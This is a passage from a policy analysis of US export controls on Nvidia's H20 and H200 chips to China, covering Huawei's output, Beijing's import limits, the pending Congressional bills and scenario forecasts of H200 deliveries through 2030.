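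| Institute for Progress, range of analysts' estimates (October 2025) | 150,000–550,000 | 240,000–610,000 |
| McGuire, median scenario (December 2025) | 320,000 | 650,000 |
| McGuire, high scenario | 640,000 | 1.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security, average of estimates (January 2026) | Not given | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | About 550,000 (800,000 chips) | 880,000 (1.5 million chips) |

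The lower estimates now look wrong. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. But the research firm IDC later counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025 alone, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026, Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half, which is a lot but fits its recent growth.

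All these figures measure peak rates. If the DeepSeek researchers were right that a 910C does only 60 percent of an H100's work in practice, Huawei's useful output is smaller than the peak figures indicate.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to stop being the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, half use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

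Huawei's roadmap shows its chips improving slowly. The Ascend 950 has a lower peak computing rate than the 910C it follows. Huawei plans to double that rate with the 960 in late 2027, roughly matching the H100, and double it again with the 970 in late 2028. Most of the gain would have to come from using more silicon per chip, because Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. The 980 would follow in 2029 and the 990 in 2030.

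Huawei's 950 is comparable to the H200 only in a narrow sense, although some industry analysts consider the two roughly comparable overall, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The 950 reaches about 2,000 teraFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, the same rate as the H200 with 8-bit numbers, but at 8 bits it is half as fast. The more common version, the 950PR, also has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, so it competes with the H200 for some work but hardly at all for the rest.

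### How large the shortage is

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in inventory, according to IFP. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect rationing, so true demand may have been lower. But those orders exclude any chips the companies wanted from Huawei.

Suppose the two million were the total demand, and every buyer preferred an H200 to a Chinese chip. Huawei's output for the year was about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The four next-largest Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, which might add another 600,000 if their chips were similarly powerful. That would still leave room for about 500,000 H200s before any Chinese chips went unsold.

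Chinese buyers had received roughly 60,000 H200s by late October, far below that level. The 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved by May would have exceeded it, so on these deliberately pessimistic assumptions they could have taken some sales from Chinese chipmakers. If demand had been closer to the 3.4 million chips companies sought licences for, all the approved chips would have added to the total, roughly doubling what Huawei supplied that year.

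In June 2026 Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. Companies with enough chips would also be unlikely to pay three times the previous year's price for an H200 server. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that China doesn't need the H200 to compete in AI, because it already has about a quarter of global computing capacity. That share would suggest a milder shortage, but a country can have many data centres and still lack good AI chips.

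### What happened to Huawei in each episode

US policy changed Nvidia's access to China several times within two years. These changes come close to natural experiments, but other things changed at the same time.

| Period | Nvidia's sales under the policy | Huawei | What confuses the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early April 2025 | About 1 million H20s in 2024, then about 380,000 | Stockpiled processors and memory | Huawei expected tighter controls on its own suppliers |
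| April to July 2025 | No H20s | Shipped over 300,000 chips in January–June | Customers had H20s in stock, and chips take months to make |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | About 5,000 H20s | Raised production | Beijing discouraged H20 purchases, and SMIC's yields improved |
| February to October 2026 | About 60,000 H200s | Shipped 572,000 chips in January–June | Beijing limited imports, and demand for AI grew |

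Competition from Nvidia does not appear to have discouraged Huawei in 2024. Nvidia sold an estimated million H20s that year, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated by IEEE ComSoc, yet Huawei was trying to make as many chips as it could. It was still using intermediaries to get Ascend processors from TSMC, which made nearly three million of them for Huawei across 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before new American controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of them went to Huawei. Huawei probably stockpiled because of American controls, as supporters of the sales could argue, but the controls that mattered most were those on its suppliers, and selling H20s did not remove them.

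The April 2025 ban might have been the best test if it had lasted longer. AI Proem's *What the Revival of H20 Exports from the US to China Means* describes it as a temporary boost for Huawei and SMIC, some of which Nvidia could reverse once sales resumed. Orders may well have risen, but output could hardly have increased in response, because Epoch AI estimates that it takes five months to get from the start of memory production to a finished Ascend, and the ban ended within three. IDC's half-year figure also combines the months before the ban with those during it.

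After the reversal, Nvidia sold so few H20s that Huawei faced almost no new competition. The state-run China Daily reported in August 2025 that weak demand for the H20 gave Chinese chip designers an opening (*Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip lacklustre in China*, Asia News Network, 2025). Huawei raised production from the middle of the year, but an article reposted on SemiWiki credits Huawei's work with SMIC on yields, the share of chips that are usable. That work would have raised output even without the reversal.

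The 2026 figures do not settle whether Nvidia's sales displace Huawei's. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44 percent from the first half of 2025, a drop of about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by up to 270,000, about half that number. But Huawei had also redesigned its main chip to use memory that China could supply in volume, so it would probably have made most of those extra chips even if Nvidia's shipments had not fallen. Testing for displacement would require comparing Huawei's sales with the number of chips it could have made, and no public estimate is precise enough for that.

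The H200 deliveries were too small to have a measurable effect on Huawei. ByteDance's 10,000 chips would have cost about $400 million at $40,000 each, while the company planned to spend $5.6 billion on Huawei chips the same year, according to ChoZan's *Huawei AI Chips*. ByteDance seems to have been buying whatever it could get from both Nvidia and Huawei, as buyers do in a shortage.

### Conflicting market shares

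Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to practically zero is hard to reconcile with other figures. According to ABC News, Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia would have 8 percent and Huawei 50 percent in 2026. IDC later put Nvidia's share at 34 percent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 percent, with Alibaba's chip unit T-Head at 7 percent, Cambricon at 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin at 4 and Hygon at 3.

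These numbers probably describe different sets of chips. IDC's share implies 678,000 Nvidia accelerators, when the company was selling almost no H20s or H200s in China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC didn't specify which products it counted or whether they included the B200 and B300. The count may include weaker graphics cards that need no licence, or restricted chips that arrived by other routes. Huang's figure makes sense only for the advanced data-centre chips that Nvidia sells openly.

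Market share is also poor evidence of displacement. Nvidia's share falls when it sells fewer chips, even if Huawei's sales don't change. A share of units also counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. Li (2026) makes a related distinction between market share and use in frontier training in the headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, which fits what Chinese developers say they use.

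### How Beijing protects demand for Chinese chips

The Chinese government gives domestic chipmakers a market that Nvidia can't easily take. State procurement lists favour AI chips from companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, and ByteDance was reportedly barred from using more Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80 percent of domestic demand. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also protected the market for domestic chips.

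A strict 80 percent rule would limit imports to a quarter of domestic production. If Chinese companies made 1 million H100-equivalents, buyers could import only 250,000, even if they wanted more. Nvidia could no longer take sales from Huawei, but China would also give up a great deal of computing power.

That cost led some opponents of the sales to expect Beijing to relent. McGuire called the refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and the Institute for Progress thought the restrictions would be short-lived or become narrower. But Beijing also held back when offered the much better H200, so protecting domestic chipmakers seems to have been a real aim.

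Beijing's protection of its chipmakers complicates the arguments of both sides in the American debate. This protection makes it harder for Nvidia to displace Huawei. But Chinese officials apparently took the risk of displacement seriously, because they would have had less reason to protect their companies if they had been certain those companies would sell every chip anyway. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes a similar debate in China over whether to buy H200s.

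### Does Huawei need the money?

Huang has said that export controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, less than a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's estimate assumes Nvidia's products and prices, but Huawei can't supply enough chips to take over that market.

The better argument for Huang's side is that $12 billion still pays for a lot of research, and that orders from Huawei encourage Chinese memory companies to expand. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the largest of them, to go from using 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. If Nvidia could sell freely, investors might put less money into that expansion.

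Critics reply that Beijing would fund domestic chipmakers instead. In CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, Michael Horowitz said that flooding China's market to drive out domestic investment had failed in every other product category for 20 to 30 years. Jessica Brandt added that Beijing had committed itself to self-sufficiency long ago, for strategic reasons. She suggested renting computing power to Chinese companies, since the United States could cut off access later. In testimony to Congress, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) likewise called it a myth that China would become "addicted" to American chips and stop developing its own. BusinessWorld reported that Matt Pottinger called the administration's theory a "fantasy".

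Sacks also wanted as much of the world as possible to use American technology. At the same briefing, McGuire agreed with the goal but said it should mean American chips in American clouds running American models. Selling chips to Alibaba would help a Chinese cloud run Chinese models. Sacks's best answer is that Alibaba will build its cloud anyway, and that it's better for Nvidia if Alibaba's engineers keep writing for CUDA.

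McGuire's forecasts are a weakness in his case. He presented 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimates, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Critics of the controls can fairly say that analysts keep underestimating the company. His main conclusion still holds, because even on Epoch AI's figures Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

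### The effect on software

Even during a shortage, Nvidia's sales could slow Huawei's software development, which depends on the scarce time of good engineers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia benefits when leading AI developers push its chips to their limits. The developers find faults and bottlenecks, and Nvidia fixes them and uses the lessons to design its next chip. Export controls could create the same cycle for Huawei by making Chinese developers work on Ascend chips.

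DeepSeek illustrates both possibilities. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with the company's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Without Nvidia chips to go back to, it might have kept working on the problem with Huawei. Its more recent work on Ascend chips came when it couldn't buy enough computing power elsewhere.

Beijing's reported policy of reserving H200s for training would weaken this cycle where Huawei needs it most. Huawei would still sell chips for inference but would learn less from the hardest training runs. With only 60,000 H200s to share, Chinese developers still had good reason to improve Huawei's software in 2026. Several hundred thousand more would have given the best of them an easy way to avoid that work.

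## Whether the loosened policy can last to 2030

The policy of selling H200s to China probably won't last unchanged to 2030. About once a year since 2022, the United States has changed its rules on the best AI chip China can buy. Nvidia, Beijing and several parts of the US government can each stop the sales, and most could do so within days. Nvidia had already stopped shipping by early December 2026, when Congress was close to passing new limits on chip exports. Those limits would ban Blackwell chips but leave the H200 available under licence, so sales could restart.

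### Who can end or extend the sales

| Who | Instrument | How fast it acts | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Instruction to the Commerce Department | At once for a halt; about five weeks for the H200 rule | Another instruction, from him or a successor |
| BIS | Letter to a single company | The same day | A second letter, or licences |
| BIS | Rule | On publication, after weeks or months of drafting | Another rule |
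| BIS | Refusing or delaying licences | At once | Granting them |
| Congress | Statute | About a year | Another statute, or an expiry date |
| Nvidia | Decision to stop shipping | At once | Its own decision, while it has licences and stock |
| Beijing | Unpublished limits on imports | Days or weeks | Quiet permission to buy |

The sales can continue only while the US government, Nvidia and Beijing are all willing to trade, so any one of them can stop the sales. If each were willing 80 percent of the time, and their decisions were unrelated, all three would be willing at once only about half the time.

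The president has the most freedom to act. BIS formally writes the rules, but it belongs to a department whose head he appoints, and in November 2026 the White House showed that it could have a rule written outside the agency. BIS (2026) announced its new rule on remote computing as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." If the White House turned against the H200, support inside BIS would therefore do little to keep the sales going.

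Congress is slow, but it is the only one of these actors that can bind a future president. The next administration can reverse any change the executive branch has made to chip export controls since 2022, whether it tightened or loosened them, without a vote in Congress.

### Washington in early December 2026

The remote-use rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced American chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s. It also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

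Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips it bought. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

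At the end of the hearing, the committee authorised Scott by voice vote to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he failed to appear on 17 December, and no senator objected aloud (Faisal, 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). Lutnick had already agreed to testify. Some lawmakers wanted to go further and take away his authority over export controls, while the White House said Trump had complete confidence in him (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*).

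Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They will then choose hearing topics and issue subpoenas, and they can attach conditions to the Commerce Department's budget. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, co-sponsored the main Senate bill on chip exports and will probably chair the committee.

### What the bills would do

| Bill | Main provision | Progress by 8 December 2026 |
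|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers must serve American customers before exporting to China | Passed the Senate in 2025, but dropped from that year's final defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class exports to China for 18 months; adds congressional review for weaker chips | In the final text of the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | In the final text |
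| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | In the final text, in a softer form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad | A separate bill, but the final text requires licences for remote access |

The defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, sets military policy for the year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might fail alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January 2026, according to the Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). In July, senators added the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to their draft of the defence bill. That month the House passed its own draft by 216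 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

Scott endorsed the three chip measures on 3 December, the last approval they needed to be included in the compromise between the House and Senate. A senior House Republican released the compromise text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

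The text is much milder on the H200 than Scott's speech. It would ban Blackwell exports, which Trump already refuses to allow. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the Senate version, said the text would write the January H200 rule's controls into law, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In his summary, Banks says that before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports won't reduce American supply, break existing limits on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. He also says the department couldn't issue blanket approvals.

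Congress would get 30 days to block licences for chips below the banned level, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This power is probably weaker than it sounds, because the House version copies the process for arms sales, in which Congress has to enact a joint resolution to stop a sale, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The president can veto such a resolution, as Trump did in 2019 with all three that Congress passed against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Senate failed to override him. If the final text works the same way, the review would mainly delay H200 licences by a month and make them public. The publicity could still deter some sales, since BIS's approvals drew little attention until a House committee published them.

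An earlier, much harsher House version would have ended existing licences and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Banks's summary of the Senate version lists no such step.

### What a veto would require

If Trump vetoed the defence bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. The 216 House votes for the bill in July fell far short of that, but that draft was partisan, and final defence bills usually attract support from both parties. When Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

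Trump could more easily block a bill passed late in the session. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If he received the bill less than ten days before then, not counting Sundays, he could block it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress could not override him. The new Congress would have to start again, though it would have Democratic majorities and many Republicans who had already supported the measures.

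A veto seems unlikely. The Blackwell ban matches Trump's stated policy, and Banks has presented the bill as support for that policy. If Trump signed the bill in December, the ban would also expire around June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. He has said that Blackwell sales might become acceptable at about that time.

### Pressure to tighten and pressure to loosen

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The consensus seems real, since Republican committee chairmen and Warren back the same bills. But it grew out of a scandal about smuggling and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a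 spy. The complaints are mainly about diverted chips and rented computing power, and many of the proposed remedies would not restrict licensed H200 sales.

Trade talks, however, create pressure to keep the controls loose, as they did when the H20 returned in July 2025. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats held a news conference to put pressure on Trump when he met Xi in September 2026. Chips are a convenient concession because Trump can offer them without a vote in Congress. The H200 may have little value as a concession while Beijing limits imports of it, and a statutory ban would stop him from offering Blackwell instead until 2028. If talks broke down, he could also withdraw the H200 to put pressure on Beijing.

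Nvidia's lobbying, with White House support, got the GAIN AI Act removed from the 2025 defence bill. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The company has less reason to fight the new measures, which would ban sales that it can't make anyway. It has announced that cloud customers outside the United States must use Nvidia's tracking software for chips, which is similar to what the Chip Security Act would require.

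Trump's support for Huang is harder to interpret. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him under pressure from the president and that this caused anger in both parties. Huang still has a powerful ally, but he owes his job partly to a president who could ask him not to ship chips to China. His reinstatement also gives lawmakers a reason to take decisions about chips away from the president.

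The remote-use rule could increase Chinese demand for H200s. Chinese developers have relied on rented computing power abroad, which the rule makes harder to get. If they can't replace it with domestic chips, Beijing will have more reason to relax its import limits. The rule might therefore revive H200 exports to China, provided that Nvidia is willing to ship.

### How long earlier policies lasted

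The policies below are defined by the best Nvidia data-centre chip that Washington would let Chinese companies buy. Each runs from the decision or announcement that started it to the one that replaced it.

| Policy | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 and A800 without a licence | 7 October 2022 | 17 October 2023 | 12 months |
| H20 without a licence | 17 October 2023 | 9 April 2025 | 18 months |
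| H20 blocked | 9 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 3 months |
| H20 under licence | 14 July 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 5 months |
| H200 under licence | 8 December 2025 | Still in force | 12 months so far |

No policy has lasted more than 18 months. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 after four months, although it was not formally repealed until November 2026. It isn't in the table because it covered the whole world.

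The table contains four changes in 50 months, or one every 12 to 13 months. About 49 months remain until the end of 2030. If changes came at random at the same average rate, the expected number by then would be about four, and the chance of none would be:

e^(−49 × 4/50) ≈ 2 percent

This number is imprecise because it rests on only four events. A standard 95 percent range for the underlying rate runs from about 1 to 10 changes per 50 months, which puts the chance of no change between almost zero and 34 percent. The changes also weren't independent, since three came within eight months in 2025, under one president who was negotiating with China at the time.

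The record supports planning for at least one more change, but it is almost no help in predicting the direction, since two of the four changes tightened the policy and two loosened it. It also covers only what Washington permitted, not what China received.

### The 2028 election

Americans elect their next president on 7 November 2028. The new administration takes office on 20 January 2029, so it will govern for nearly half of the period from December 2026 to the end of 2030. That administration could order an end to H200 licensing on its first day, or extend licensing to newer chips unless Congress had renewed the Blackwell ban.

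The election result may matter less than the change of president. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls, so a new president from either party would face pressure to show they were stricter than Trump. But presidents of both parties have let Nvidia sell some chips to China, and a new one might want a trade agreement too. A policy introduced late in Trump's term would be especially vulnerable to reversal, as the AI Diffusion rule was.

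The campaign could affect the policy earlier. The Blackwell ban would expire about five months before the vote, and candidates would have to say whether they wanted to renew it. Approving Blackwell sales during the campaign would hurt Trump's party politically, so he might wait until after the election, when he would have about ten weeks left in office.

### Three paths to 2030

The policy could follow three broad paths, which differ in how often Chinese companies can actually buy chips at the H200's level or above. The probabilities are rough judgements.

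| Path | What happens | Events that would mark it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Few or no licensed deliveries through 2030 | Nvidia sells its Chinese stock elsewhere; BIS restores the presumption of denial; Congress extends the ban to H200-class chips; Beijing tells companies to stop applying | 35 percent |
| Intermittent | Deliveries restart, then stop for months at least once | Nvidia resumes under existing licences; approvals follow summits; BIS halts sales by letter; a new president reviews the policy in 2029 | 50 percent |
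| Open | Deliveries continue for most of 2027–2030 and include better chips over time | Beijing lifts its import limits; BIS raises the 21,000 TPP limit; the Blackwell ban lapses and BIS licenses a Blackwell chip; the next president keeps the policy | 15 percent |

The market could close even if Washington does not ban the H200. In early December 2026, H200 sales were legal but had stopped, and they will not resume unless Nvidia decides they are worth the political trouble. A restart looks unlikely while Congress is still investigating the company. The longer the halt lasts, the less attractive the H200 becomes compared with newer Chinese chips.

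The intermittent path seems most likely because the actors have conflicting motives and can easily reverse most of their decisions. Sales could restart because Trump has used chips in trade talks before, Nvidia has hundreds of thousands of H200s, and Chinese buyers were paying high prices in October. But a restart would probably lead to another confrontation with Congress, and the change of president in 2029 could interrupt sales again.

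The open path depends on the most conditions. Nvidia and Beijing would both have to change course, Congress would have to let the Blackwell ban expire, and the next president would have to accept Trump's policy. A broad trade agreement that covered chips could meet several of these conditions at once, so the path's probability should be put at more than a few percent. The clearest early sign would be Beijing allowing large chip imports into the mainland.

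## How many H200s could reach China by 2030

By the end of 2030, Chinese buyers could have received from about 60,000 H200s, if Nvidia never resumes sales, to nearly 1.8 million, if Washington and Beijing both keep allowing them. If sales start and stop, the total would be roughly 330,000. Deliveries each year can't exceed the smallest of four numbers: how many chips BIS licenses, how many Beijing lets in, how many Nvidia can or will supply, and how many Chinese companies want at the price.

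### The four limits in 2026

| Limit | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licences | About 880,000 | Approved by 11 May, including some AMD chips |
| Beijing's permission | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report, July |
| Nvidia's supply | At least 700,000 | Stock in December 2025 |
| Demand | Over 2 million | Orders reported by January |
| Delivered by late October | About 60,000 | Estimated from Nvidia's revenue |

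Beijing's limit was the tightest, but deliveries came to less than a third of it, mainly because the market was open for only about one quarter. Beijing began to relax only in July, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November. A projection therefore has to account for the months when one party blocks the trade, as well as the number of chips each party would accept.

The figure of 60,000 chips could be somewhat low. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC*, Nvidia planned in December 2025 to charge around $27,000 per H200. At that price, its $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October would amount to 89,000 chips. But memory became much more expensive during 2026, so Nvidia probably charged more than it had planned. Sales in the previous quarter would add at most 22,000 chips at $40,000 each, since Hopper shipments to China were under 1 percent of the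 $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue given in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

### What Nvidia can supply

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nvidia had 700,000 chips in stock, including 100,000 GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with a central processor, and that it would have to make another 1.3 million to fill its Chinese orders.

Nvidia changed its H200 production plans repeatedly. In December 2025 it asked TSMC to start making more of the chips, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips*. In early March, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had stopped production and shifted the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin systems. Less than two weeks later, Huang said Nvidia had licences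 and purchase orders for many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026).

Nvidia hasn't published how many chips it made after the restart, but the known figures are consistent with a small number. Subtracting 60,000 deliveries from the original 700,000 leaves 640,000, enough to account for the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November. But Nvidia may have sold some of the old stock elsewhere and replaced it with newly made chips.

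New H200 production would have to compete with better chips for silicon and high-bandwidth memory. Two H200s use about as much of both as one B300, but together have only about half its TPP. The table compares what Nvidia would earn from two H200s and from one B300, using the B300's 2025 price of $53,000 and subtracting the 25 percent tariff from the H200 revenue.

| Price of one H200 | Two H200s, after tariff | One B300 |
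|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | $40,500 | $53,000 |
| $35,300 | $53,000 | $53,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $53,000 |

Nvidia thus has a reason to make new H200s for China only if it can charge more than about $35,000. The real threshold is probably higher, because B300 prices may have risen since 2025 and Nvidia should earn more by using the same factories for Rubin. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said the Hopper shipments were reducing the company's overall profit margin. The tariff alone could explain this, because if it takes a quarter of the price, the gross margin can't reach Nvidia's usual 75 percent.

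Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. The company's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, and then to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). While Nvidia is telling investors that it can't meet demand, it will struggle to make the promise about American factory capacity that the January rule requires.

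Without large Chinese orders, Nvidia will probably stop making Hopper chips in 2027 or 2028. It once moved Hopper capacity to Rubin when sales to China looked doubtful. Rubin also uses a newer type of memory than the H200, so memory companies will have less reason to keep making the old type as Blackwell production winds down. If the shortage eases in 2028, H200s would no longer take capacity from better chips, and Nvidia could keep making them for China for another year or so. It could also sell from stock after production ends.

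### What Chinese companies would buy

Two million H200s at $27,000 each would cost $54 billion. TechInsights similarly estimated demand at $40 billion to $50 billion in December 2025, assuming unlimited supply. According to The Decoder, ByteDance alone planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026. That would buy 350,000 H200s at $40,000 each, but ByteDance is known to have received about 10,000.

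Orders are a poor guide to how much buyers would take, as the RTX Pro 5500 shows. Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million of these weaker, licence-free cards, although Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million for all markets in 2027, according to Reuters reporting cited in *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (杨, 2026). At the list price of about $11,400, the orders are worth $68 billion. Nvidia warned partners that it might fill only 5 to 10 percent of them, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have a strong incentive to order more than they need. Still, companies that order this many weaker cards would presumably take a lot of H200s.

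The H200's appeal will fall as Chinese chips improve. By 2029 it will be five years old and, if Huawei keeps to its roadmap, will have half the computing rate of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 970. H200 server prices had tripled by October 2026, which suggests that it was not yet too late for Nvidia in China, although James had argued in August that it was.

Huawei probably won't make enough Ascend 970s for everyone, so some companies would still want H200s, but at lower prices. If parts are scarce and Nvidia can earn more by making newer chips, it would stop making H200s even though buyers remained.

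### Why earlier forecasts ran high

Most forecasts since August 2025 have overestimated sales to China, some enormously. The table also includes demand estimates and conditional statements, because readers often took them as forecasts.

| Date | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Kress: $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in one quarter, if political obstacles eased | About $50 million |
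| December 2025 | TechInsights: $40 billion to $50 billion of H200 demand, without supply limits | $2.4 billion sold in the quarter to October 2026, and under $0.9 billion in the one before |
| December 2025 | SiliconANGLE: first H200 orders filled by February, from stock | First substantial deliveries in the summer |
| July 2026 | The Information: Beijing might admit up to 200,000 H200s | About 60,000 by late October |
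| August 2026 | Nvidia: no Chinese data-centre chip revenue in its outlook for the next quarter | $2.4 billion |

The high forecasts were mostly based on demand or American permission and assumed that Beijing would allow the imports. That mistake was understandable for the H20 in August 2025, since Chinese companies had bought almost every one they could get before the ban. By December, Beijing had been discouraging H20 purchases for months, and The Decoder and others noted that China hadn't yet decided whether to admit the H200. But the large order numbers got more attention than the need for China's approval.

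Nvidia ended up with far more H20s and H200s than it could sell in China, although analysts had worried that supply shortages would limit sales. TrendForce's *2025 China Market* (2025) warned in July 2025 that TSMC's capacity could hold back H20 sales, but it also noted that customers had placed no significant new orders, which proved a better predictor of sales. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit H200 deliveries.

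Licences were an equally misleading guide to sales. Nvidia disclosed early in 2026 that it had received a licence in February for "small amounts" of H200s but had earned nothing from it.

Nvidia's outlook was closer for most of this period because the company assumed zero. This was more a cautious accounting choice than a prediction, and it proved wrong once shipments began. The $2.4 billion it left out was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. A forecaster who extends the November halt to 2030 could make the same mistake.

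### Three scenarios to 2030

The yearly figures below are this reference's own calculation. They count H200s that Nvidia sells under licence to Chinese buyers and leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Year | Sales never resume | Small batches | Full delivery and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 0 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 2028 | 0 | 120,000 | 500,000 |
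| 2029 | 0 | 60,000 | 400,000 |
| 2030 | 0 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 330,000 | 1,760,000 |

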